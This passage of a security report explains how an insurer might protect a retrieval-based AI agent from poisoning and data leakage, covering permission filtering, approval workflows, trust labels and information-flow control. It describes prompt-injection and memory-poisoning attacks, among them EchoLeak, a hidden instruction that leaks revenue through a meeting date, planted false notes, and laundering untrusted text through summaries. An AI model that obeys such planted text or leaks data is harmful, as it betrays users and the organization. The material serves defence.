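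The simplest remedy is to discard the supplied vectors and compute new ones from the approved text. This took 73 seconds for 1,745 passages on the Raspberry Pi. At speeds measured on a laptop GPU, five million passages would take about two and a half hours with MiniLM and more than five days with the larger BGE-M3. An organization that keeps compressed vectors can instead compare the compressed codes with its own and then overwrite them, which blocked all 60 altered vectors. The signed manifest should also include the embedding model's version and settings and a hash of the table used for compression.

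Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that sells software in this field, but they released their code and data for others to check. The insurer avoids most of the problem by embedding its own documents. It would be exposed if it bought a ready-made index or let another company write to its vector database.

### Bills of materials and dataset standards

The insurer can keep detailed records of its own documents, but for a model it buys, it relies on what the supplier discloses. Software companies use bills of materials to list the components in a program, and several groups have extended them to AI.

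In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first list of what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain for an AI system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven groups of entries, one of which covers the identity and provenance of datasets. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the list also includes hashes, the model's ancestry and the sensitivity of its data. The list supplements the entries for ordinary software, for which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) gives general guidance.

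CycloneDX and SPDX are machine-readable formats for these lists. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they extended SPDX to cover datasets and training. They checked the result against regulations, six industry uses, interviews with practitioners and one industrial case. These checks are evidence that the format is practical, but they don't show how widely companies use it.

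Another standard describes datasets themselves. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote the first version. In March 2025, OASIS (2025), a standards organization, announced that it would develop the standard further with backers including IBM, Intel and Microsoft. OASIS (2026) reports that its committee approved a draft for public review in May 2026 with six votes, one more than it needed. OASIS also reports that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets, built the Alliance's earlier framework into its model descriptions.

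Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets, has wider support. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face and two other major platforms support it, and that the research conference NeurIPS required it for dataset submissions in 2026.

Content credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, attached to the file. They could help the insurer examine a photograph of water damage, for example by showing which software edited it. The NSA warns that credentials alone do not show whether content is true, and a claimant could submit a genuine photograph of someone else's kitchen.

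### How much documentation is missing

A standard form does not help much if people leave it blank. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated CycloneDX documents for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. Only 39% named any dataset, while 73% gave a licence. Almost all had a description, but only 211 (0.2%) of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

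No statement of intended use was found for any of the 97,940 models. That seems unlikely to be the publishers' fault alone, so the software that generated the documents may be responsible for some of the gaps. Even so, a buyer who checked only that a document existed would learn very little about the data.

Disclosure of training data has also become less common among the models people download most. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that, in a sample of popular models, those with disclosed training data received over 79% of downloads in 2022 and only 39% in 2025.

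Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers that introduced datasets and found that the papers documented an average of 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. Over 90% described the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than 25% included collection dates. Human reviewers checked the results for only 102 of the papers, and a dataset's web page may contain details that its paper omits.

Even medical datasets can lack provenance records. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known collections of medical images against its own proposed standard, and they averaged 8% on provenance. Three had no record of who made each annotation or how. Low scores are partly to be expected because the collections are older than the standard, but a hospital still couldn't trace a wrong annotation in those three to its source.

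The insurer should treat a blank dataset field as unknown origin, not as a sign that the data is clean. It can keep a better record of its own fine-tuning. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that writes and signs a bill of materials during training, including hashes of the datasets. Such a record would let the insurer show which 20,000 past claims went into its model. This is much harder to reconstruct after someone has edited or deleted the files.

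## Controlling who can read and who can write

Labels and provenance records have no effect until software uses them to allow or refuse access. Read controls prevent users from using the agent to get documents they couldn't open themselves. Write controls limit which people and programs can add text that the agent will rely on, which determines whether poisoning is possible.

### How search gets around file permissions

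A file system checks permissions whenever someone opens a file. Search software has to read every file to build its index, so it usually runs under a service account that can open everything. The index stores the text as passages and vectors, but it omits the permissions unless the software copies them too. If a claims handler at the insurer asks the agent what a colleague earns, the search can return a personnel file that the handler has no right to open.

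Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested this at the software company Red Hat. They created three fictional departments with 100 documents each, then asked 300 questions on behalf of users in one department about documents belonging to another. Without a permission check, 98–100% of these questions brought back at least one forbidden passage. With the check, none did. It limits the results to this set:

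{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

D is the corpus, q is the question and θ is the lowest relevance score the system accepts. P(u, d) is the decision on whether user u may read document d. An ordinary search applies only the relevance condition.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search, while a commercial language model took several seconds to answer. It also blocked all 90 questions containing instructions meant to extract forbidden documents. Without it, 62–80% of those questions retrieved another department's data. The check runs outside the language model, so persuasive wording can't affect it.

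The access check has to run on the organization's server, because a user could alter an app on their own computer to skip it. The agent's other tools need the same check. An agent that queries the payroll system under its own account can reveal salaries even if the document search is secure.

### Where to check permissions

The simplest design filters before the search, so the database considers only passages the user may read. This can improve answers as well as protect secrets. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) reports a test on a medical corpus with nine permission groups. In an unfiltered search, eight or nine of the top ten results were documents the user was not allowed to read. Removing these documents before the search raised recall (the share of relevant permitted material that the search found) from 0.28 to 0.44.

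Some databases can't filter during a search. The system then fetches extra candidates and discards the forbidden ones. Suppose it needs k passages, fetches α times as many, and a share h of them is forbidden. It runs short when:

h > 1 − 1/α

If the system fetches five times as many passages as it needs, it will have too few permitted ones whenever more than 80% of the candidates are forbidden. In Arceo and Narsing's test with this setting, recall fell from 1.000 with 100 passages in the corpus to 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000, because forbidden passages took nearly all the candidate places. If an employee of the insurer may read 2% of the corpus, and forbidden passages are as likely to match as permitted ones, 25 candidates will include an average of 0.5 permitted passages.

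Late filtering is also riskier. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences, cites a test in which fetching first and checking permissions afterwards exposed forbidden text on 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's late filter returned no forbidden text to users, so the two studies probably counted different things as exposure. Either way, the filter has to run before the software builds the prompt.

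Filtering the model's answers is a poor substitute for access control. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed eight-word sequences matching a protected source. It stopped the model from copying long passages, but an attacker using three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts because the model could paraphrase them.

A third design keeps a separate index for each group of users. It suits a few clearly separate collections, such as personnel files. With many overlapping groups, the organization has to store the same document several times and update every copy when the document changes.

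The system can also check in the original file system whether the user may open each passage the search finds. This uses current permissions, but each check takes time, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates.

| Design | Leakage | Answer quality | Delay | Stale permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | None if permissions are correct | All permitted documents compete | About 5 ms in the Red Hat test | Until the index receives the change |
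| Filter after the search | Forbidden text leaves the database but need not reach the model | Falls as the forbidden share rises | 1–3 ms, plus a larger search | Depends on which permissions the filter uses |
| Separate indexes | None between groups if documents are in the right index | Good within a group | Small, unless a question needs several indexes | Until someone moves the document |
| Check at the source | None if the source is correct | Same as filtering after the search | One request for each candidate | None |

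If the index copies permissions every night, a handler who leaves the fraud team at noon can still search its files until the next copy. The database adds a much shorter delay. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how long a document stayed searchable after it should have disappeared. The median was about 0.3 seconds with the database's two looser consistency settings, while with the two stricter ones no search returned the document once the change was complete.

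*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes a production system that gave outdated answers and in one case leaked another customer's documents. The paper proposes keeping vectors, dates and permissions in one database so that a single query can apply all three. The insurer could do this and then check the permissions of the few remaining passages at the source. Filtering in the query would preserve answer quality, and the final check would catch permissions withdrawn since they were last copied to the database.

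All four designs depend on correct permissions. Liu and colleagues report that some defences became vulnerable when 5–10% of document labels were wrong, which is about the error rate of the classifiers the insurer might use to assign the labels.

Correct labels also fail if the software ignores them. Organizations can set a policy that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files, from using items with certain labels. According to a Microsoft advisory quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a code error let Copilot use items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, dates the first report to 21 January 2026. An organization can check for such faults by putting a harmless labelled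 document in every kind of folder and asking the assistant about each one after every update.

### Letting a language model decide who may read

Keeping permissions up to date is tedious, so some researchers have tried describing each role in plain language and letting a model judge requests. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to check both the question and the answer against the user's role. The researchers tested it on 603 Dungeons & Dragons spells, each restricted to certain kinds of character. They used 389 questions, 261 that the system should block and 128 that it should allow.

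The best version made the right decision 85% of the time. It blocked 91% of the forbidden requests, and 87% of the requests it blocked were forbidden. These figures imply the following counts:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 261 forbidden requests | about 238 | about 23 |
| 128 legitimate requests | about 35 | about 93 |

A user can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 9% chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed at least once with this probability:

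1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, but it shows why 85% accuracy is far too low to protect secrets. The system also refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests.

A simple filter that matched the user's role to a tag on each document was right 91% of the time and blocked 98% of the forbidden requests. Some of its errors happened because the answering model could answer questions about the published game without the documents, which would be less of a problem with private company files. Lorenzo and colleagues used small models that an organization can run itself, and newer ones would probably do better. They acknowledge that even a small rate of missed forbidden requests may be unacceptable for classified documents. A model could still be useful as an extra check behind fixed permissions, where its mistakes can't give anyone new access.

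### Separating groups by changing the vectors

Another approach builds the permissions into the vectors. A trusted server applies a secret transformation, such as a rotation, to every vector in a permission group. It transforms an authorized user's question in the same way, so the question matches only documents in that group. The organization could then store several groups in another company's database without giving that company the keys.

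One version adds a marker to each vector. The markers of different groups are at right angles to each other, and M sets their weight. If the original vectors have length 1, the similarity scores have these limits:

- Same group: at least (M² − 1) / (1 + M²)
- Different groups: at most 1 / (1 + M²)

Every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one when M² > 2. The formula guarantees only the order, so a search could still return forbidden documents if a group has fewer permitted documents than the number of results.

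In Nouyep and colleagues' tests, none of the transformed systems returned a forbidden document, and search quality matched that of filtering first. But the transformations did not hide the vectors well. An attacker with 200–400 pairs of original and transformed vectors could undo the transformation accurately enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten search results. With 200–1,800 pairs, the attacker could write questions that worked for a group they did not belong to. Recovering the original vectors can also expose the documents, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from its vector, as Liu and colleagues describe.

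Getting those pairs for another group would require help from the database company or a similar breach. The company could much more easily work out which documents belonged to the same group. Clustering the stored vectors would show this almost perfectly, without any pairs or keys. The insurer could use transformed vectors as an extra layer of protection with an outside host, but its own server would still have to check who was asking.

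### When another person can influence the answer

Checking the user's permissions doesn't protect documents if an outsider can influence what the agent does with them. Aim Labs found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an attacker only had to email an employee. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, instructions in it could make Copilot send confidential text to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

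Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the vulnerability record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Ravia reports that Microsoft found no affected customers. Copilot read documents that the employee was entitled to read, and an outsider's email determined where the text went, so the flaw did not depend on a mistake in the employee's permissions.

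Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, written at Microsoft, propose checking the permissions of everyone involved. If U is the set of participants, the agent may use only these documents:

{d ∈ D : P(u, d) = permit for every u in U}

In one example, Bob emails Alice asking for a meeting. Her assistant follows a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. The draft reply suggests 7 May, which would reveal to Bob that the revenue is $7 million. Alice could approve it without noticing anything wrong, and a filter looking for financial data would probably miss it. Under the proposed rule, the assistant would not retrieve the revenue figure for a reply to Bob unless Alice explicitly agreed.

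This rule would have covered EchoLeak only if Copilot had counted the author of a retrieved email as a participant, along with the people in the conversation. The drawback of this stricter version is that the agent could no longer combine an outsider's email with any document that person can't read. The insurer's agent could answer customers from the published policy wording and their own claim files, but it would need a separate process to apply the confidential payment rules and return only a decision.

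### Why one fine-tuned model can't have several permission levels

Retrieval software can enforce permissions by leaving out restricted documents before they reach the model. It can't filter fine-tuned weights this way, because no part of them corresponds to a single document.

Bhatt and colleagues explain why the usual remedies are inadequate. An output filter can't identify which training document an answer came from. Differential privacy, which adds randomness to training to limit any single record's influence, still allows some leakage. It is also designed to protect individual records, but a business secret may be spread across hundreds of them, and protecting a group that large can make the model much less useful.

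One solution is to give a model only to people who may read everything it was trained on. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a service for fine-tuning models on company data. The administrator can name the users and train the model on the documents that all of them may read. Otherwise, software looks for a biclique, which is a set of people and a set of documents in which every person may read every document.

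Finding the largest such combination can take too long, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Take each distinct permission list as a possible group of users.
2. Collect all the documents that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Choose the combination with the most pairs of people and documents.

Suppose the insurer has 2,000 guides open to all 115 employees in one office, 20,000 past claims open to 110 of them, and 3,000 fraud files open to 10 of those 110.

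| Users of the model | Documents for training | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 115 employees | 2,000 | 230,000 |
| 110 claims and fraud staff | 22,000 | 2,420,000 |
| 10 fraud staff | 25,000 | 250,000 |

The method would choose the model for 110 people. The number of people is only a guide to usefulness, because the fraud team may get more value from its own model.

Under this rule, the insurer should not use the model it fine-tuned on past claims to answer customers, because customers may not read each other's claims. It can use the original model for customers and keep the fine-tuned one for staff. It also has to withdraw a person's access to the fine-tuned model if they lose access to any document used in training. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing permissions to later work.

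### Why read controls don't stop poisoning

Suppose someone adds a sentence to the insurer's public help page saying that burst-pipe claims never need an inspection. Everyone may read the page, so it passes every permission check and the agent can retrieve it for any customer or employee. The agent could retrieve a poisoned fraud file for only a few people. A false statement is therefore more dangerous in a document with a low confidentiality level, because it can reach more answers.

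Read controls can limit how many claims a poisoned document can affect. If the agent can retrieve a customer's email only while handling that customer's claim, the email can't affect anyone else's. But a dishonest customer mainly wants to affect their own claim, and read controls don't prevent that. To keep false text out of the rules, the insurer has to control who can write them.

### An admission procedure for the insurer

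When the insurer raised its inspection threshold from $1,000 to $1,500, the head of claims alone approved the new version. Anyone who deceived that person or took over their account could have changed what the agent pays. For rules that determine decisions, the insurer should require approval from a second person who did not write or submit the change.

The second approver needs to confirm the change with whoever decided it or in a record such as the meeting minutes, because two people who read the same convincing forgery may both approve it. The procedure also has to cover deletions and changes to labels or permissions. Removing an exclusion can do as much harm as adding a false rule, and marking an old draft Approved can have the same effect as editing a current document.

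New material should wait in quarantine, in storage the search software can't reach, until it passes the checks. The alternative is to let the agent use it while the checks are running. Xu and colleagues compared these policies in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, using 600 posts from online discussion groups and six planted texts. They slowed the checks to imitate a backlog and counted how often searches returned a planted text.

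| Policy | Poisoned results (median) | When clean documents became searchable |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49 | Almost at once |
| Check before use | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Use during the check, with no time limit | 34 | Almost at once |
| Use during the check, for at most one second | 7 | Almost at once, followed by a gap of about 5.3 seconds |

The time limit prevents a backlog from leaving unchecked text in use indefinitely. If T is the limit and δ is the time the system takes to hide a document, the agent can use an unchecked document for no longer than T + δ. The system also hides clean documents if their checks are late. A news service might accept these drawbacks in return for speed, but the insurer has no reason to activate a payment rule before it is approved.

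The zero in the table depends on a check that makes no mistakes. Xu and colleagues also tried a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 planted texts of the kind it was designed for. It caught only 4 of 64 when the attacker added natural-sounding text, and it wrongly refused 65 of 320 clean posts. Checking the source alone isn't enough either. In a test they cite, an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often as with no defence. Software can move suspicious documents to the front of the queue, but a person who knows the rules should decide on anything that affects payments.

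The insurer might apply the procedure as follows.

| Material | Who may add or change it | Condition for use |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules | Named claims staff | Approval by a second person, who confirms the decision |
| Published policy wording | Legal team | Approval by a second member of the team |
| Staff decisions in past claims | The handler of the claim | Supervisor's review before the insurer uses them for fine-tuning |
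| Customer email | Anyone | Automatic filing as Unverified, for use only in that customer's claim |
| Web pages | Staff may propose a page | Quarantine until an employee approves a saved copy |
| Shared drives | Any employee | Separate index that the agent does not use for payment decisions |
| Agent memory | The agent | Use only in the same claim, unless an employee approves wider use |
| Cached answers | The agent's software | Same users and same document versions as the original answer |

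Write controls should cover software as well as people. The ingestion service should be the only account that can add to the main index, and it should accept only documents on the manifest of approved files. The search service needs only to read the index. If one account does both jobs, a fault in the search service could let an attacker insert passages without approval.

The agent needs its own narrow write permission. It may save a note that a customer has sent two photographs, but it should not be able to save a customer's claim about the inspection rules as a note that applies to every future case. Software has to enforce this limit, because an instruction hidden in an email could cause the model to ignore a rule in its prompt.

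Administrators can often bypass all these controls. The insurer can require two people for direct changes to the index and send an alert whenever a passage appears without a matching approval. It can't put customer email through the same approval, because the agent has to read new messages to do its job. The insurer instead needs to limit what the agent can do in response to unverified text.

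## Using trust labels when the agent answers or acts

Software can use integrity labels to rank trusted material higher, limit how much untrusted material reaches the model, or stop untrusted material from triggering actions. The last approach has the best test results, but it works only if the label stays with the text when the agent summarizes or copies it.

### False notes in an agent's memory

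David Kasabji of Conscia explains in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that an attacker can plant a fact in an agent's memory, and that the agent may act on it weeks later in a conversation the attacker takes no part in.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the damage from a very simple attack of this kind on Aegis, an open-source memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. The questions came from LongMemEval, a standard test in which each answer is somewhere in about 50 earlier chat sessions. Karunanidhi stored each exchange from those sessions as a separate note, which gave about 250 notes per question.

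For each of 120 questions, a language model then wrote three short exchanges stating a wrong answer, such as 15 music playlists when the user had 20. The exchanges contained no commands, and the model wrote them in a single attempt without testing them against the search. The 360 false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory.

Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The agent answered each question from the 15 notes that best matched it. Three of those notes were false every time, and a false note always ranked first.

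Aegis also screens notes before storing them. It checks for malformed input, then for secrets such as passwords, then for known patterns of planted commands, and finally has a language model check them. In a separate test, this screening caught 208 of 250 indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious-sounding words. It refused none of the 360 false notes.

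The check for secrets alone caught 155 of the 208 by finding text that resembled passwords or keys, so the screening was worse at recognizing commands than these figures indicate. But a better detector would probably not have helped, because a note saying "15 playlists" is wrong only in its number.

### Ranking trusted notes higher

Aegis also uses trust labels when it searches. It gives each note m a score for the question q:

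score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + other terms

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the note and the question, and τ is the numeric value of the note's trust label. The weights w_s and w_t set how much each counts. Notes from the user's own conversations have τ = 0.7, and notes from untrusted channels have τ = 0. The label records how a note arrived, so an untrusted note may well be true.

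Suppose a genuine note g competes with a false note p, and the other terms are equal. The genuine note ranks higher when:

w_s · sim(q, g) + 0.7 · w_t > w_s · sim(q, p)

Rearranging this gives the largest advantage in similarity that the trust term can overcome:

sim(q, p) − sim(q, g) < 0.7 · w_t / w_s

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so the margin was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false notes reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was. The trust term was therefore too weak to offset that gap.

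Karunanidhi then tried w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which raises the margin to 0.544.

| Setting | Accuracy | False notes among those retrieved | False note ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, trust term off | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, stronger trust term | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The small gain with the shipped weights could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The stronger trust term clearly helped, but in this memory only the false notes were labeled untrusted. In practice, harmless material also arrives through untrusted channels, so Karunanidhi built two more memories. In one, 18.7% of the notes were harmless but untrusted, and none of these contained an answer. In the other, the notes containing the answers were untrusted and there were no false notes.

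| Memory | Accuracy, trust term off | Accuracy, stronger trust term |
|---|---|---|
| False notes, plus harmless untrusted notes without answers | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| No false notes, but the answers are in untrusted notes | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The 0.7000 is a best case, because the trust term removed irrelevant notes along with the false ones. In the other memory, the search found none of the needed evidence for any question. An untrusted note had to be 0.544 more similar than a trusted one to outrank it. If the trusted notes have a similarity of 0.5, an untrusted note would need an impossible similarity above 1. The agent at least failed safely, saying it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers in that test.

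The stronger weight also excluded all the genuine evidence from untrusted channels, but not all the false notes. In the first memory, false notes still took about 1.3 of the 15 places (8.8%) because they closely copied the questions.

The insurer would run into this problem immediately, because the facts of a claim are in customers' emails and invoices, which are Unverified. A strong trust term would fill the prompt with approved rules and leave out the invoice that the agent is supposed to assess.

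These results come from one memory system, one embedding model and one answering model. A useful setting might exist for a memory whose notes vary more in similarity. The tests on the two additional memories cost $11.22 in model fees, so an organization can afford to repeat them on its own data before relying on trust-based ranking.

### Limiting the amount of untrusted material

Karunanidhi proposes reserving a set number of places in the prompt for untrusted notes instead of changing scores. A false note could not take more places by matching the question closely, and genuine untrusted evidence would not be excluded altogether. Karunanidhi did not build or test this.

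The existing results suggest that such a limit would have to be strict. The false notes took only three of 15 places in the undefended test, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. Reserving places for genuine evidence might not help much either. In the memory with harmless untrusted notes, the search found 99% of the genuine evidence with the trust term off, but accuracy was only 0.3167 because the model often failed to use that evidence.

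Another approach limits how much a source can change what the agent already believes. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives each new observation this reliability:

r = min(provenance, content)

Convincing wording can't raise an observation above the ceiling set by its source. In a simulation, an attacker sent large numbers of false observations to overturn a belief supported by four trusted ones. The attack never worked when the channel's trust level was 0.5 or lower, but the protection failed above about 0.55. The protection also requires an existing trusted belief, which the agent may lack when it learns something new.

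*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu et al.) also limits how long unchecked documents stay in use, but until the deadline they compete with checked ones on equal terms. None of these limits controls what the agent does with the untrusted text that gets through.

### Stopping untrusted text from triggering actions

Information-flow control follows data through a program and checks where it came from before the program does anything important with it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that labels all data coming into an agent, passes the labels on to anything made from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. Like the permission check on retrieval, this check runs outside the language model.

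For integrity, the check can use the same minimum rule as derived data. If an agent wants to use a tool with inputs a₁ to aₙ, the software allows it only when:

min( I(choice of tool), I(a₁), …, I(aₙ) ) ≥ required level

The agent's choice of tool has a label because untrusted text may have influenced it. In a simple agent, one customer email lowers the label of everything the model does afterwards, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

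CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs. Ordinary software runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it.

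Suppose a claims handler asks the agent to find a plumber's invoice in an email and save the total in the claim file. The plan is complete before any model opens the email, so a command in the email can't add a payment to the plan. But the email can still contain a false total. Separating the models protects the sequence of actions but not the data used in them, which needs a further rule. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also makes this distinction.

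CaMeL checks such rules when the plan reaches each tool. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. One of their sample rules covers payments:

Always: if the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source.

The rules can also require one step to come before another, such as confirmation before a payment. If a plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planning model how the plan broke it, and the model can try again. The check covers every path the plan might take, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

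Companies that use several agents need to pass trust labels from one agent to another. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one agent reads a planted command in a database and passes the text to a second agent. Both agents treat the text as untrusted, so the command can't change what either does.

### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

A fixed plan doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what a document says. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the main model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and gives the main model only a reference, such as "email 1", which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents.

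If the main model needs information about the text, it can get it from a quarantined model in a fixed form, such as a yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little for a hidden command, so an organization can let it influence an action that free text is not allowed to influence. The answer may still be wrong, because a false statement in the email can change a no to a yes.

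Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. An undefended agent using GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task 152 times. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its label checks off and to zero with them on.

The checks also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

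| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some failures happened because GPT-4o handled the references badly. OpenAI's o1 did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks, and current models would probably do better still. But many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules should prevent when the file is untrusted. A better model won't make those tasks possible, so someone has to approve the file or the action.

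The labels in this test were also unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could arrive in a field with a trusted label. An organization can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Microsoft has since added FIDES to its software for building agents as an experimental feature, which *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* introduced in May 2026. If an action breaks a rule, the software can block it or ask a person to approve it. By default, the software hides untrusted results from the main model. If a developer turns this off, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted.

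In this version, if a developer forgets to label a tool's data, the data counts as trusted and public. Microsoft is asking users whether to reverse that default. The insurer should treat unlabelled data as Unverified from the start, so that a missed label causes a refusal that staff notice rather than a payment that goes unnoticed. It also needs to keep approval requests rare, because people who see too many stop reading them carefully.

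### Keeping documents away from the model that answers

Rules about actions don't stop a false document from changing an answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, address this by never letting the model that writes the answer read the retrieved documents. Four components divide the work:

1. The extractor reads the documents and turns each statement into a short claim, such as "burst-pipe claim, requires, inspection".
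2. The auditor compares claims from different documents and rejects suspicious ones.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesizer writes the answer using only those claims.

Extraction removes commands and persuasive wording, but a false claim is still false afterwards. The auditor therefore gives each claim c a risk score:

R(c) = I(c) · (1 − S(c))

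In this formula, I(c) is the claim's influence, measured by how much the answer changes without it. S(c) is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with the claim. The auditor rejects claims with a score above 0.65. A false claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. The same claim scores 0.45 and passes if half the related claims agree with it.

Yu and colleagues tested the system against texts like those from Confundo, the attack designed to survive splitting and rewording. Across five datasets with about 50 questions each, the attack success rate fell from 27.5% to 2.1%. Asking a single model to look for contradictions lowered the rate only from 34% to 24% on two of the datasets, and the model sometimes detected a contradiction but still gave the attacker's answer.

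Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when there was no attack. It got 78–86% of those right, compared with 46–67% for an ordinary system that answered everything. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the ordinary system. It also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

The 2.1% figure is uncertain, because the success rate on one dataset was 2.0% in the main test but 26.5% in a second sample of 100 questions. The system is also vulnerable to an attacker who plants several documents that support each other. In a test of that strategy, 63.3% of the attacks got past both the auditor and the gate.

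Integrity labels would help because the auditor counts how many documents agree but doesn't consider who wrote them. Yu and colleagues suggest adding provenance to the audit. The insurer could require an Approved source for any claim about its rules, so that ten matching emails could not support such a claim.

### How labels get lost

All these controls need the right label at the moment of decision. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways for an attacker to make untrusted text look trusted:

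- The agent summarizes an outside document in its own words and saves the summary as its own note.
- A trusted tool receives the attacker's text and returns it, so the text appears to come from the tool.
- The attacker plants several items that agree, and the agent mistakes them for independent confirmation.

Louck calls this laundering. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because agents summarize and copy text as part of their normal work.

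Summaries easily lose labels. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had six small language models write memory notes without telling them to track sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 95.8–100% of the notes presented outside text as the user's own history, an established procedure or something similar. In other scenarios, notes written by one of these models led to an unauthorized action 93.3% of the time. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes the same loss in coding agents that summarize long sessions to save space, even those with no memory feature.

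Louck's remedy is that the label follows the origin. Software sets the label when text first arrives, based on the channel it came through, and stores it where the agent can't rewrite it. Anything made from untrusted text stays untrusted, including a summary or the output of a trusted tool. Before an important action, the software looks at the value that matters most, such as the account that will receive a payment:

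1. If the value did not come from untrusted memory, the action may go ahead.
2. If it did, at least two independent trusted sources must confirm the value.
3. Without that confirmation, the user must approve this exact action.
4. Otherwise, the software refuses.

The second step lets the agent use outside information. When Louck removed it, the agent completed 77% of its tasks instead of 96%. Two sources count as independent only if different organizations or departments run them and they don't get their data from the same place. An approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and the agent can use it only once.

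Louck proved three theorems about a simplified memory, using a program that checked every state it could reach:

- If a defence judges a note by its wording, or by a record of its sources that summarizing can break, an attacker can get an untrusted note to trigger an action.
- Without a record of each note's origin from the moment the agent stores it, no rule in the model prevents this.
- With such a record, and with the two ways of allowing an action described above, an untrusted note can never trigger an action by itself.

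The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two confirmations. For the third theorem, the program checked 3,270 states. Louck extends that result to larger memories by showing that no single step can break the rule, though part of this argument was done by hand.

The experiments used eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

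| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
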